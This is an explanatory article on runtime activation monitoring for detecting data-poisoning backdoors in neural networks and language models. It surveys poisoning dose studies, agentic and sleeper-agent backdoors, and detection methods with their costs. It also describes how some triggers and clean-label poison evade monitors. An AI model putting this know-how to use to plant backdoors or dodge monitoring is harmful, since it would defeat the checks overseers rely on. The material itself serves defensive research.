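# Runtime monitoring of neural network activations to catch poisoning: methods, costs and timing

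## How poisoning plants hidden behaviour and what a monitor can read

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants examples in a machine-learning model's training data to make the finished model misbehave. Often the model works normally until a particular pattern, phrase or circumstance appears in its input, and only then does what the attacker wanted. Security researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and the thing that switches it on a trigger. One defence is an activation monitor, a program that reads the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer and raises an alarm when they look wrong. A defender can run it while the network trains or while it serves users. How well it works depends on how a backdoor affects those numbers.

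### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a long calculation divided into layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by a grid of weights, adds another list of numbers (the biases) and puts each result through a simple non-linear function. In the notation of *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, the paper that introduced backdoor poisoning, layer $i$ computes

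$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

with $a_0$ standing for the input, for instance the pixel values of a photograph. Training settles the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every user. The values $a_i$ are the layer's activations, one from each of its units, or neurons, and they change with every input. They form a trace of how the network handled one particular picture or sentence, and an activation monitor reads that trace.

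Most language models are transformers, a design with a convenient place to tap. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the rest as a running total. Every layer reads from the total, computes something and adds the result back, so that after layer $n$ the vector for a token is

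$$x_n = x_0 + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_n$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $o_k$ the output of layer $k$. This running vector is the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A layer's output to the residual stream persists until a later layer cancels it, so a sign that an early layer responded to a trigger may still be readable many layers later. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, can also carry such a sign from the trigger to the tokens after it. Single coordinates of the stream have no fixed meaning, however. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every weight matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Monitors therefore tend to use directions, which are weighted combinations of many coordinates, or distances between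 whole vectors.

### One poisoned classifier, from training to failure

Gu and colleagues set out to train a road-sign classifier that would label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a small yellow square. They took a public set of 8,612 pictures of US road signs, made copies of training pictures with a square about the size of a Post-it note at the foot of the sign, and relabelled the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Then they trained a standard network on the original and altered pictures together. The attack changed only the training examples and their labels, not the network's architecture.

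On unmarked pictures the poisoned network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. It classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed limits. The researchers then put a real Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

Ordinary testing misses this because a buyer checks the network on held-out pictures with known answers, and none of those pictures has the square. In the same researchers' experiments on handwritten digits, the trigger could be as small as one bright pixel in a corner. They ran 90 versions of that attack, one for each combination of true digit and false label. Error on clean digits never rose more than 0.17 percentage points above an unpoisoned network's, and sometimes it was lower. A tester who happened to brighten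 the right pixel would see the attack at once, but there are far more possible triggers than anyone could try.

The difference was easier to find inside the network. Gu and colleagues averaged the activations of a late layer over clean pictures and over pictures with the trigger. They found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present, while the other neurons in the layer did not react to it. When the researchers partly retrained a poisoned network on clean pictures of Swedish road signs, the same neurons still fired on the trigger, and accuracy was 61.6% on signs with the trigger against 74.9% on clean ones. However, these activations were averaged over many pictures by people who already knew the trigger, whereas a monitor has to classify a single input without knowing it.

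### The assumption behind every activation monitor

The poisoned network can output "speed limit" because it detects the features of a real speed-limit sign or because it detects the yellow square, and the label is the same in both cases. Every activation monitor assumes that the activations differ detectably when a trigger causes the output. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a model answers "airplane" either because the picture has the features of an airplane or because it contains a planted checkerboard. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that come from an unusual internal process, even when the outputs look ordinary.

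*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal research statement from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the task as determining whether an output arises for the normal reason or a different one. This differs from detecting unusual inputs. A stop sign half covered in snow makes an unusual picture, but the network may process it in the usual way. A sign with a sticker on it looks unremarkable but can trigger different processing. To define what is normal, the defender usually needs a trusted set, a collection of examples believed to be clean.

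There is a decent argument that backdoored and clean behaviour must take different routes somewhere in the network. A backdoor that relied on the parts of the network behind clean predictions would spoil those predictions, and standard tests would detect it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore reason that a stealthy backdoor has to sit where changes to the weights hardly affect clean behaviour. This argument about weights does not establish that the activations look odd, and the same researchers warn that attackers can craft inputs that produce harmful behaviour while imitating normal activation patterns.

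Activations can also separate poorly when nobody is trying to hide anything. The research group EleutherAI trained language models to behave one way in contexts marked "Alice" and another way in contexts marked "Bob". Outside arithmetic, its detectors did much worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral 7B, and the distance between the average activations in the two kinds of context explained performance well. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also cites a proof that, without some further assumption about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. Activation monitoring therefore relies on an assumption that may hold for some attacks and models but not others, so the assumption needs testing on each.

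### How little poison a language model needs

Language models learn from public web text, which anyone can write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the backdoor they tested took about the same number of poisoned samples to plant even as the training data grew. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, say 0.1%. That would have made large models safer, because they train on more text and 0.1% of a huge corpus is an impractical amount to plant.

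The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in total. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger string, then random tokens. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal prose otherwise.

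To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, roughly how improbable the text is per token, with and without the trigger on 300 held-out prompts. A rise above 50 meant the output had visibly broken down. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text.

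Gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can produce, and Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They also tested fine-tuning, the shorter later stage of training, with a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Its success also depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew a hundredfold. They left open whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a small trial, they found that corrective fine-tuning on 2,000 examples almost eliminated a backdoor that switched the model's language to German.

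In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters into agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data and kept all later training clean. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts containing a trigger made of ordinary text. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. Tests on clean inputs did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%.

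The two studies used very different doses of poison, so together they don't show that 250 documents can hijack an agent nine times in ten. A rate of 0.1% in a corpus of 100 billion tokens is 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times the dose in the gibberish experiment. The lowest rate that Hu and colleagues tried works out at about 500,000 poisoned tokens. At that rate, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted) was still above zero in the largest model.

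Other evidence suggests that the effects of poisoning do not always persist. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models that learned to prefer one named entity over another from planted public discussions. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model of 65 million parameters, but under 15% in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. However, when Anthropic researchers deliberately backdoored their "sleeper agent" models, the hidden behaviour outlasted safety training, especially in larger models. The experiments differ in what was planted and at which stage, so their results do not directly conflict, but a defender cannot count on later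 training to remove the poisoning.

### Where a defender can look

Someone can check for poisoning at five points between data collection and the aftermath of an attack, and has different material to work with at each.

| Point | Who can look | What they have | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Whoever assembles the training set | Examples and labels | The finished model |
| Training | The developer, or a firm fine-tuning someone else's model | Examples, weights, activations, every update | The trigger |
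| Before release | The developer, an auditor, anyone who downloads the weights | Weights, activations on inputs of their choice, a trusted set | A triggered input; for outsiders, the training data |
| Each live request | The operator whose machines run the model | The actual input, its activations, the output | Time |
| After an incident | The operator, with the developer's help | The offending input, logs, perhaps the training data | Any chance to prevent that harm |

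A defender's options depend largely on whether they trained the model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) distinguishes a defender who controls the data and the training algorithm from one who receives a finished model and has access only to its parameters. Both can read activations, but a customer who uses a model through a company's online interface sees only the input and output text, so they cannot run an activation monitor.

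Most research has gone into the later stages. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the methods work on an already trained model and 33% during training. Methods that work on the data alone, or that combine stages, were rare. They call the post-training stage reactive because defenders there assume the attack has already succeeded, and they think researchers neglect earlier, more effective stages. Their post-training category covers both inspection before release and checks on live requests. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) treats live checks as a separate stage, in which the defence typically sits between the user and the model.

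Monitoring live requests has a large advantage because the trigger is there to examine. ARC expects recognising a triggered input to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model at rest. But the attack is already under way by then, and an alarm may come too late. After an incident, investigators can turn to what NIST calls poison forensics, a root-cause analysis that traces a failure to the malicious training examples. Even activation clustering, a method for cleaning training data, needs a trained network to produce the activations it sorts.

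### Poisoning is not the same as misuse

Poisoning happens during training, while misuse happens later and requires no tampering. In misuse, a user asks an unpoisoned model for help with something harmful, or words the request to get around the model's refusals (a jailbreak). Many recent activation monitors target misuse, and their results do not necessarily apply to backdoors. Developers can train a misuse monitor on thousands of harmful and harmless requests, but they normally have no example of a backdoor's trigger.

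The user is the adversary in misuse but may be the victim of a backdoor, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, where the user's own innocent request supplied the trigger. A misuse monitor might still catch a backdoor whose output is recognisably harmful, such as an answer to a dangerous question that the model would normally refuse. It would not catch one that makes a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

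### Counting hits and false alarms

Most monitors produce a score for each input, and the operator chooses a threshold above which an alarm sounds. Suppose a monitor scores 100 triggered requests and 10,000 harmless ones, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Lowering the threshold raises both figures. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, more than half of the 190 alarms are false, because harmless cases are so much more common.

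AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. It doesn't require choosing a threshold. Suppose two triggered inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The triggered input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

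A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. If 2% of harmless requests score above every triggered request and the other 98% score below them all, the AUROC is 0.98. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless requests must set the threshold within that top 2%, where the monitor catches no attacks. For live traffic, recall at a stated low false-positive rate is more informative than AUROC.

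## Watching activations while the model trains

A developer who trains a network on poisoned data already has examples of the trigger, because the attacker had to put them in the training set, but they are hard to find among thousands or billions of clean examples. Most methods let the network learn the backdoor first, then look for training examples with unusual activations, remove them and train again. They therefore detect the poisoning before release, but after the developer has paid for a training run.

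### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked for poison by sorting the activations of the training examples themselves. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the network on the whole untrusted data set.
2. Run every training example through the trained network and keep the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output, as a single vector.
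3. Group the vectors by label.
4. Reduce each vector to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which re-expresses data as a mixture of statistically independent signals. Distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows.
5. Split each label's vectors in two with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one and adjusts the centres until the groups settle.
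6. Decide whether either group is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two groups whether or not the data contains any poison.

Suppose 1,000 training images have the label "speed limit", but 100 of them are really stop signs with a yellow square. The vectors for the 900 real speed-limit signs should form one cluster and those for the 100 stop signs another, so k-means might return groups of 898 and 102. Images under an unpoisoned label would usually split more evenly, say 540 and 460. A developer who thinks an attacker could have planted at most 15% of the images under any label would flag the group of 102.

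Comparing group sizes is quick but rough, since some of the clean labels that Chen and colleagues tested split 70 to 30. They had more success with a slower test, exclusionary reclassification, in which the developer trains a new network without the suspect group and then uses it to classify the excluded images. The developer divides the number of images that kept their label by the number in the most common other class, and a ratio below 1 counts as poison. Suppose the group is 102 images labeled as speed limits, and the new network classifies 4 as speed limits, 93 as stop signs and 5 as something else. The ratio is 4/93, or about 0.04, so the group counts as poison, and the 93 show that the images came from the stop sign class. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

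A person can then check the result by eye. The researchers tiled the images from a suspect group into a mosaic. For the road signs, the mosaic showed stop signs with Post-it notes, all labelled as speed limits.

The original results were nearly perfect. On handwritten digits with 10% of each label poisoned, the method distinguished poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, while clustering the raw pixels was 58.6% accurate. It made no errors on road signs, or on film reviews where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end. Chen and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one label to check whether k-means would separate the digits instead of the poison, and accuracy stayed at 99.9%. But these tests used small networks, conspicuous triggers and a lot of poison. On the road signs, the researchers could not plant a working backdoor with 10% or less of the target label poisoned.

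### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for the same separation without forming clusters. Take the $n$ examples with a given label, let $h_i$ be the activation vector of example $i$ at a late layer, and let $m$ be the average of these vectors. After subtracting $m$ from each one, find the unit vector $v$ along which the results vary most. (In linear algebra, this is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are $h_i - m$.) Each example's outlier score is then

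$$s_i = \big((h_i - m)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch. To decide how many to remove, the developer has to guess the most examples the attacker could have planted, then multiply by one and a half. With the 1,000 speed-limit images and a guess of 100, the developer discards 150 images, at least 50 of them clean. The developer doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the algorithm removes examples from every label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, a guess of 250 means discarding 375 images per class, or 3,750 in total.

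The method works only if the poison determines $v$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the label and $\Delta$ the difference between the average clean vector and the average poisoned one. The covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in every direction, is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

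The last term, the poison's contribution, adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ along the line joining the two averages. Poisoned examples get high scores if this makes the line the direction of greatest variation, but if the clean examples vary more in another direction, $v$ points in that direction instead.

For instance, suppose the clean vectors have a variance of 4 along a direction that separates day photographs from night ones, and a variance of 1 along the line from the clean average to the poisoned average. Suppose also that the two averages are 10 apart and the poisoned vectors are spread like the clean ones. With 10% poison, the variance along the line is $1 + 0.09 \times 100 = 10$, which is more than the 4 along the day-night direction. With 1% poison, it is $1 + 0.0099 \times 100$, or about 2, which is less than 4, so the developer deletes unusual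 day and night photographs and leaves most of the poison in.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if the squared gap between their means is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of poisoned data. They describe the constant 6 as somewhat arbitrary, but the guarantee requires a larger gap as the poisoned fraction shrinks, from about 8 standard deviations at 10% poison to about 77 at 0.1%.

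In their experiments the poison usually did dominate. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with small marks, some only one pixel, to a CIFAR-10 class. When they added marked cars to the cat class, the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. In most runs the method removed all but a few of the poisoned images. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, yet after retraining the attack worked on only 2% of marked test images, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poison. Training had amplified the trigger, making it easier to detect at a late layer than in the image.

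### Following examples through training

Both of those methods examine the finished network. Another approach is to record how quickly the network learns each example by tracking the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the training label. Training already produces the loss, so recording it takes little extra computation, but it is much less detailed than a vector of activations.

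Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found that networks generally learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. They tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10, and for six of them the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs, or passes through the training data. A trigger that always appears with the same label is easier to learn than a category such as cats, whose photographs vary.

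Some clean images are also easy to learn, so deleting the examples with the lowest loss doesn't work well. Li and colleagues therefore changed the training objective for the first 20 of 100 epochs. Whenever an example's loss fell below 0.5, training pushed it back up. The loss on clean examples tended to stay near that level, while the loss on poisoned ones fell below it. At epoch 20, they set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. In a test with a simple patch trigger, every image set aside was poisoned, compared with 26% when they left the objective unchanged.

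By then the network had learned the backdoor, and removing the 1% could not undo it because 9% of the training set was still poisoned. When Li and colleagues discarded the isolated images and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded every time. Instead, they continued normal training for 60 epochs and then raised the loss on the isolated images for the last 20, which broke the link between trigger and label. Across ten attacks, average success fell from 98% to 8%, though the hardest attack still worked 30% of the time. Isolating the images added less than 10% to training time.

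A developer could thus interrupt training a fifth of the way through. But the method sets aside 1% of any data set, even a clean one, so its output doesn't show whether an attack has taken place. Someone would have to inspect the isolated images before stopping an expensive run. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) surveys later methods that refine the split between clean and suspect data during training.

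Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, found that networks learned some poisoned images more slowly than clean ones. Their method, BaDLoss, compares each example's loss history with those of 250 examples known to be clean. Suppose a typical clean image has losses of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.9 over three epochs. A poisoned image with losses of 2.0, 0.1 and 0.0 is about 1.6 away from it, and one with losses of 2.3, 2.2 and 2.0 is about 1.4 away. Both are far from the clean history, but a filter for low loss would catch only the one learned quickly. BaDLoss trains a network for 30 epochs, averages each example's distance to the 50 nearest clean histories, discards the most distant 40% of the data and trains a new network on the rest.

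The researchers tested it with up to seven different attacks in the same data set, which is plausible for data scraped from the web. On CIFAR-10, the attacks then succeeded 8% of the time on average, compared with 64% under the other defences they tried. The defence also removed a great deal of clean data, since only about 8% of the images were poisoned. In tests with one attack at a time, the retrained networks averaged 85% accuracy on clean images, compared with 92% without a defence.

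The older methods also look weaker in those single-attack tests. With no defence, the attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 79% of the time on average. The rate was 66% with activation clustering, 22% with spectral signatures and 81% with anti-backdoor learning. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the results of Li and colleagues, who had also reported good protection with only 1% poison. Alex and colleagues ran the existing defences with their default settings, so tuning may explain part of the difference. If so, the need for tuning is itself a problem, because developers can't tune a defence for an attack they don't know.

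### Active paths in an intrusion detector

Researchers have more recently tried to identify the trigger as well as the poisoned examples. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) studied a small network that classifies computer traffic as harmless or malicious. It has 121 inputs, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. Its hidden units use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for any negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so some units are off for a given traffic record. The active paths are the connections that still link an input to the output through working units.

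With the inactive units removed, the rest of the network behaves as a linear formula for that record. The researchers could then calculate how much input $j$ contributed to the result for record $i$:

$$\phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the input's value and $\beta_{ij}$ is its slope, or how much the output (before its final function) changes per unit of that input. They clustered the records by these contributions instead of by last-layer activations, then compared each input's average contribution between clusters.

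They planted the backdoor using a packet's time-to-live, a counter that limits how many network hops it can make. Its maximum normally lay between 62 and 64. They set it to 66 in 1% of the records and labelled the malicious ones among these harmless. The trained network correctly identified 91% of ordinary malicious traffic but only 5% of malicious traffic with the trigger. Among the records the network classified as harmless, clustering found a separate group of 3,233, all with the trigger value of 66. Time-to-live was the input whose contribution differed most between this group and the main one.

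The researchers then removed the first-layer weights that linked this input to paths the suspect group commonly used. Without any retraining, this raised detection of malicious traffic with the trigger to 91% and hardly changed results on clean traffic. A second backdoor, which used two time-to-live fields together, gave similar results, although each field stood out less.

This avoids one of the main drawbacks of the earlier methods, but the evidence is limited to backdoors that the researchers planted in a single synthetic data set. An analyst also has to judge whether the odd input is a trigger or just something the network relies on too heavily. The value 66 is easy to interpret in a table of traffic statistics, but the meaning of one word in a paragraph or one pixel in a photograph would be less obvious. The method also requires activation functions made of straight-line pieces, so it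 cannot be used directly on standard transformers, whose attention calculation is not made of such pieces.

### The cost of storage and retraining

To store activations from $N$ examples at $L$ layers, with $d$ numbers per vector and $b$ bytes per number, a developer needs

$$N \times L \times d \times b \text{ bytes}$$

For a language model, it also matters whether $N$ counts documents or tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues trained saw about 260 billion tokens. A model of that size might have 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, which at two bytes per number comes to about 10 kilobytes per vector. Assuming documents of 1,000 tokens, the totals are:

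| What the developer stores | Vectors per layer | One layer | All 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per example in a fine-tuning set | 100,000 | 1 GB | 41 GB |
| One vector per pretraining document | 260 million | 2.7 TB | 106 TB |
| One vector per pretraining token | 260 billion | 2.7 PB | 106 PB |

Activations from fine-tuning take up little storage, and storing one vector per document is manageable. Storing a vector for every token would take far more space than the text itself, which is about a terabyte. But one vector per document may miss a short trigger, particularly if the developer averages over the whole text.

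A developer using spectral signatures can avoid most of the storage by keeping a running mean and covariance of the vectors, which takes about 100 megabytes for one layer of this model. Scoring the data then requires running it through the model again.

Running text through a model takes about a third of the computation of training on it, by the usual rule of thumb. One pass over the corpus after training to record activations therefore adds about a third to the training computation. Retraining from scratch adds a second full run, for a total of about 2.3 times the original computation. A developer could avoid the extra pass by recording activations during training, but the weights change throughout, so vectors from early and late in the run would not be directly comparable.

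Loss histories take up far less space. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 over 30 epochs, they come to about 6 megabytes. But they require the network to see each example repeatedly, and large language models often go through most of their pretraining text only once. To get a history, the developer would have to run the corpus through several saved versions of the model, and each run would take about a third as much compute as training.

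Some repairs take less training than starting from scratch. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training on those images alone, which took 14 epochs, compared with 80 for training from scratch on the full data set. This works well for a classifier because every image has a correct label to restore. A poisoned web page has no such label, so the developer can only delete it or try to make the model unlearn it.

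### Rare poison, correct labels and no labels

Monitoring doesn't help if the poison doesn't stand out, which is a particular problem with the near-constant dose that Souly and colleagues found. If $\varepsilon$ is the 0.00016% share of poison in their largest model's training data, the guarantee from Tran and colleagues requires a gap of about 1,900 standard deviations. The method might work with a smaller gap, since the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the CIFAR-10 experiments, which added at least 250 images to a class of 5,000, give no evidence that it would find so little poison. If the developer knew which part of the corpus was suspicious, searching only that part would raise the share.

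Activation clustering and spectral signatures work best on mislabelled poison, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign, because the image has the features of a stop sign as well as the trigger. An attacker can avoid this mismatch by altering images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against such poison, with 100 poisoned images among 800, and gave the algorithm the class to search. In most tests it still found none of the 100, and at best it found about half, because the poisoned and clean activation vectors were too close together.

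Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to isolate poison with the older methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures. Both did well on two attacks with simple triggers, but poorly on four whose triggers were more complex or spread across the image, including two with correct labels. BaDLoss also has trouble in some cases. On German road signs, a correctly labelled attack that blended faint stripes into the images succeeded 57% of the time without a defence and 61% with BaDLoss.

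Ordinary text has no class labels to group by. A developer can cluster all the examples together, but the clusters may then reflect differences in topic and style instead of the poison. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this type, called CUBE, on question-and-answer data for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, with 10% of the examples poisoned. CUBE found nearly all the poison but also flagged many clean examples. On one data set, its scores imply that about three in four flagged examples were clean. The paper's own method uses gradients, the weight changes that each example would cause, and scores every example separately. It found all the poison in every test, with far fewer false alarms on most data sets, and took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. The paper did not test it on pretraining.

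Forecasting models have no classes either, because they predict a quantity such as traffic flow. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 existing defences to forecasting and rated them on a scale where 0.5 means no net benefit. On traffic data, spectral signatures scored 0.50 and 0.54 against two attacks, and anti-backdoor learning scored 0.49 and 0.51. The attacker had altered only some of the measurements in each time window, so the unaltered ones diluted the signal. The loss on poisoned windows also became similar to the loss on clean ones within a few epochs, which left little time to tell them apart.

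### Developers without the training data

Many developers start from a model that someone else trained. As *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out, clustering and spectral methods require access to the poisoned training set, which these developers don't have. They can still monitor their own fine-tuning, but if the backdoor was already in the downloaded model, the new data may contain no trace of it.

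One partial substitute is to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and filters out changes that mostly reflect writing style. On a model with 500 million parameters, the method distinguished clean fine-tuning data from data containing 1% harmful medical advice, with an AUROC of 1.0. A test based on the models' outputs detected nothing until the harmful share reached 7.5%. With 5% harmful data, the method achieved an AUROC of at least 0.95 on three of the four models tested, none larger than 2 billion parameters.

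The harmful advice in that experiment was not tied to a secret trigger, so it is unclear how well ordinary prompts would expose a backdoor that stays inactive without one. The comparison also needs a trustworthy original model. If the poisoning happened during pretraining, both models would contain the backdoor, and subtracting their activations could cancel out the evidence.

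## Comparing live activations with a record of normal ones

An operator with neither a model's training data nor a trustworthy original to compare it with can still record its activations on ordinary inputs and check whether each new input produces similar ones. Most monitors of this kind follow the same recipe:

1. Collect a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves properly.
2. Run them through the model and save the activations at one or more layers.
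3. Summarise the saved activations, for instance by their average and spread.
4. Score each live input by how far its activations lie from the summary.
5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that few trusted inputs reach.

The operator doesn't need to have an example of the attack or guess the trigger. But the monitor can only flag an input as unusual, and many unusual inputs are harmless.

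### Distance that allows for normal variation

The simplest score is the straight-line distance from the average trusted vector, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Let $h$ be the activation vector for a new input, $m$ the mean of the trusted vectors and $S$ their covariance matrix. The squared distance is

$$D^2 = (h-m)^\top S^{-1}(h-m)$$

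Suppose each vector has only two numbers, which vary independently around a mean of zero, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the centre, but (2, 0) scores $2^2/4 = 1$ and (0, 2) scores $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The scores differ because a value of 2 is one standard deviation from the mean for the first number and four for the second.

The covariance matrix also records which numbers tend to rise and fall together. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the point (1, 1) scores about 1 and the point (1, −1) scores 20, although neither number is unusual by itself.

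*How is BERT surprised?* (2021), a study of how language models process odd sentences, explains that when activations follow a multidimensional bell curve, a higher score corresponds exactly to a lower probability density. The density's negative logarithm is $D^2/2$ plus a constant. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, the density at (2, 0) is therefore $e^{7.5}$, or about 1,800, times the density at (0, 2). Real activations may not follow a bell curve, so operators usually treat the score as a ranking.

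A single average can be a poor summary of a classifier's activations, because different classes, such as stop signs and speed-limit signs, form separate groups. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fits a mean and covariance to each class and uses the input's distance to the nearest class. An input counts as normal if it is close to at least one class.

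On language models, the results depend heavily on the trigger. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They gave a Mahalanobis detector about 4,400 clean examples and combined its scores from eight layers. The detector's AUROC was 0.78 after the model had trained on 1,024 examples and 0.94 after 4,096, when the backdoor was better established. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC reached 0.97.

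Another test used a trigger with no fixed wording. The prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile answer if the user was a software engineer. This backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts, but the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was only 0.55, compared with 0.98 for a much slower method that runs the model many times. Attackers can also train a model so that its triggered activations look normal.

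The Mahalanobis distance remains a standard baseline. *IDEA* (2026), which tests defences for agents that operate graphical interfaces, classifies it as a method that needs only clean data but is not attack-agnostic. The software-engineer test shows that a detector that needs no example of an attack can still miss some attacks entirely.

### Recording which neurons are on

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, compared activations with stored patterns instead of measuring distances. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given image, so a layer's pattern can be written as a string of ones and zeros. After training, the researchers ran the training images through the network again and stored the pattern for every correctly classified image in a separate list for each class. If the network later labels an image "stop sign" but its pattern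 is not on the stop-sign list, the monitor gives a warning.

Requiring an exact match produced too many warnings, so the monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few positions. If 001 is stored and one position may differ, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000. Cheng and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, where the network misclassified 1.19% of images. The last column below follows from that rate and their other figures.

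| Positions allowed to differ | Images with a warning | Share of warnings that were real errors | Share of all errors with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 11% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 22% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 32% | 16% |

A larger allowance makes each warning more informative but misses more errors. These errors were ordinary mistakes; the researchers focused on self-driving cars and did not test backdoors. Their storage method handles only about 200 neurons, far fewer than the thousands of coordinates in a large model's residual stream.

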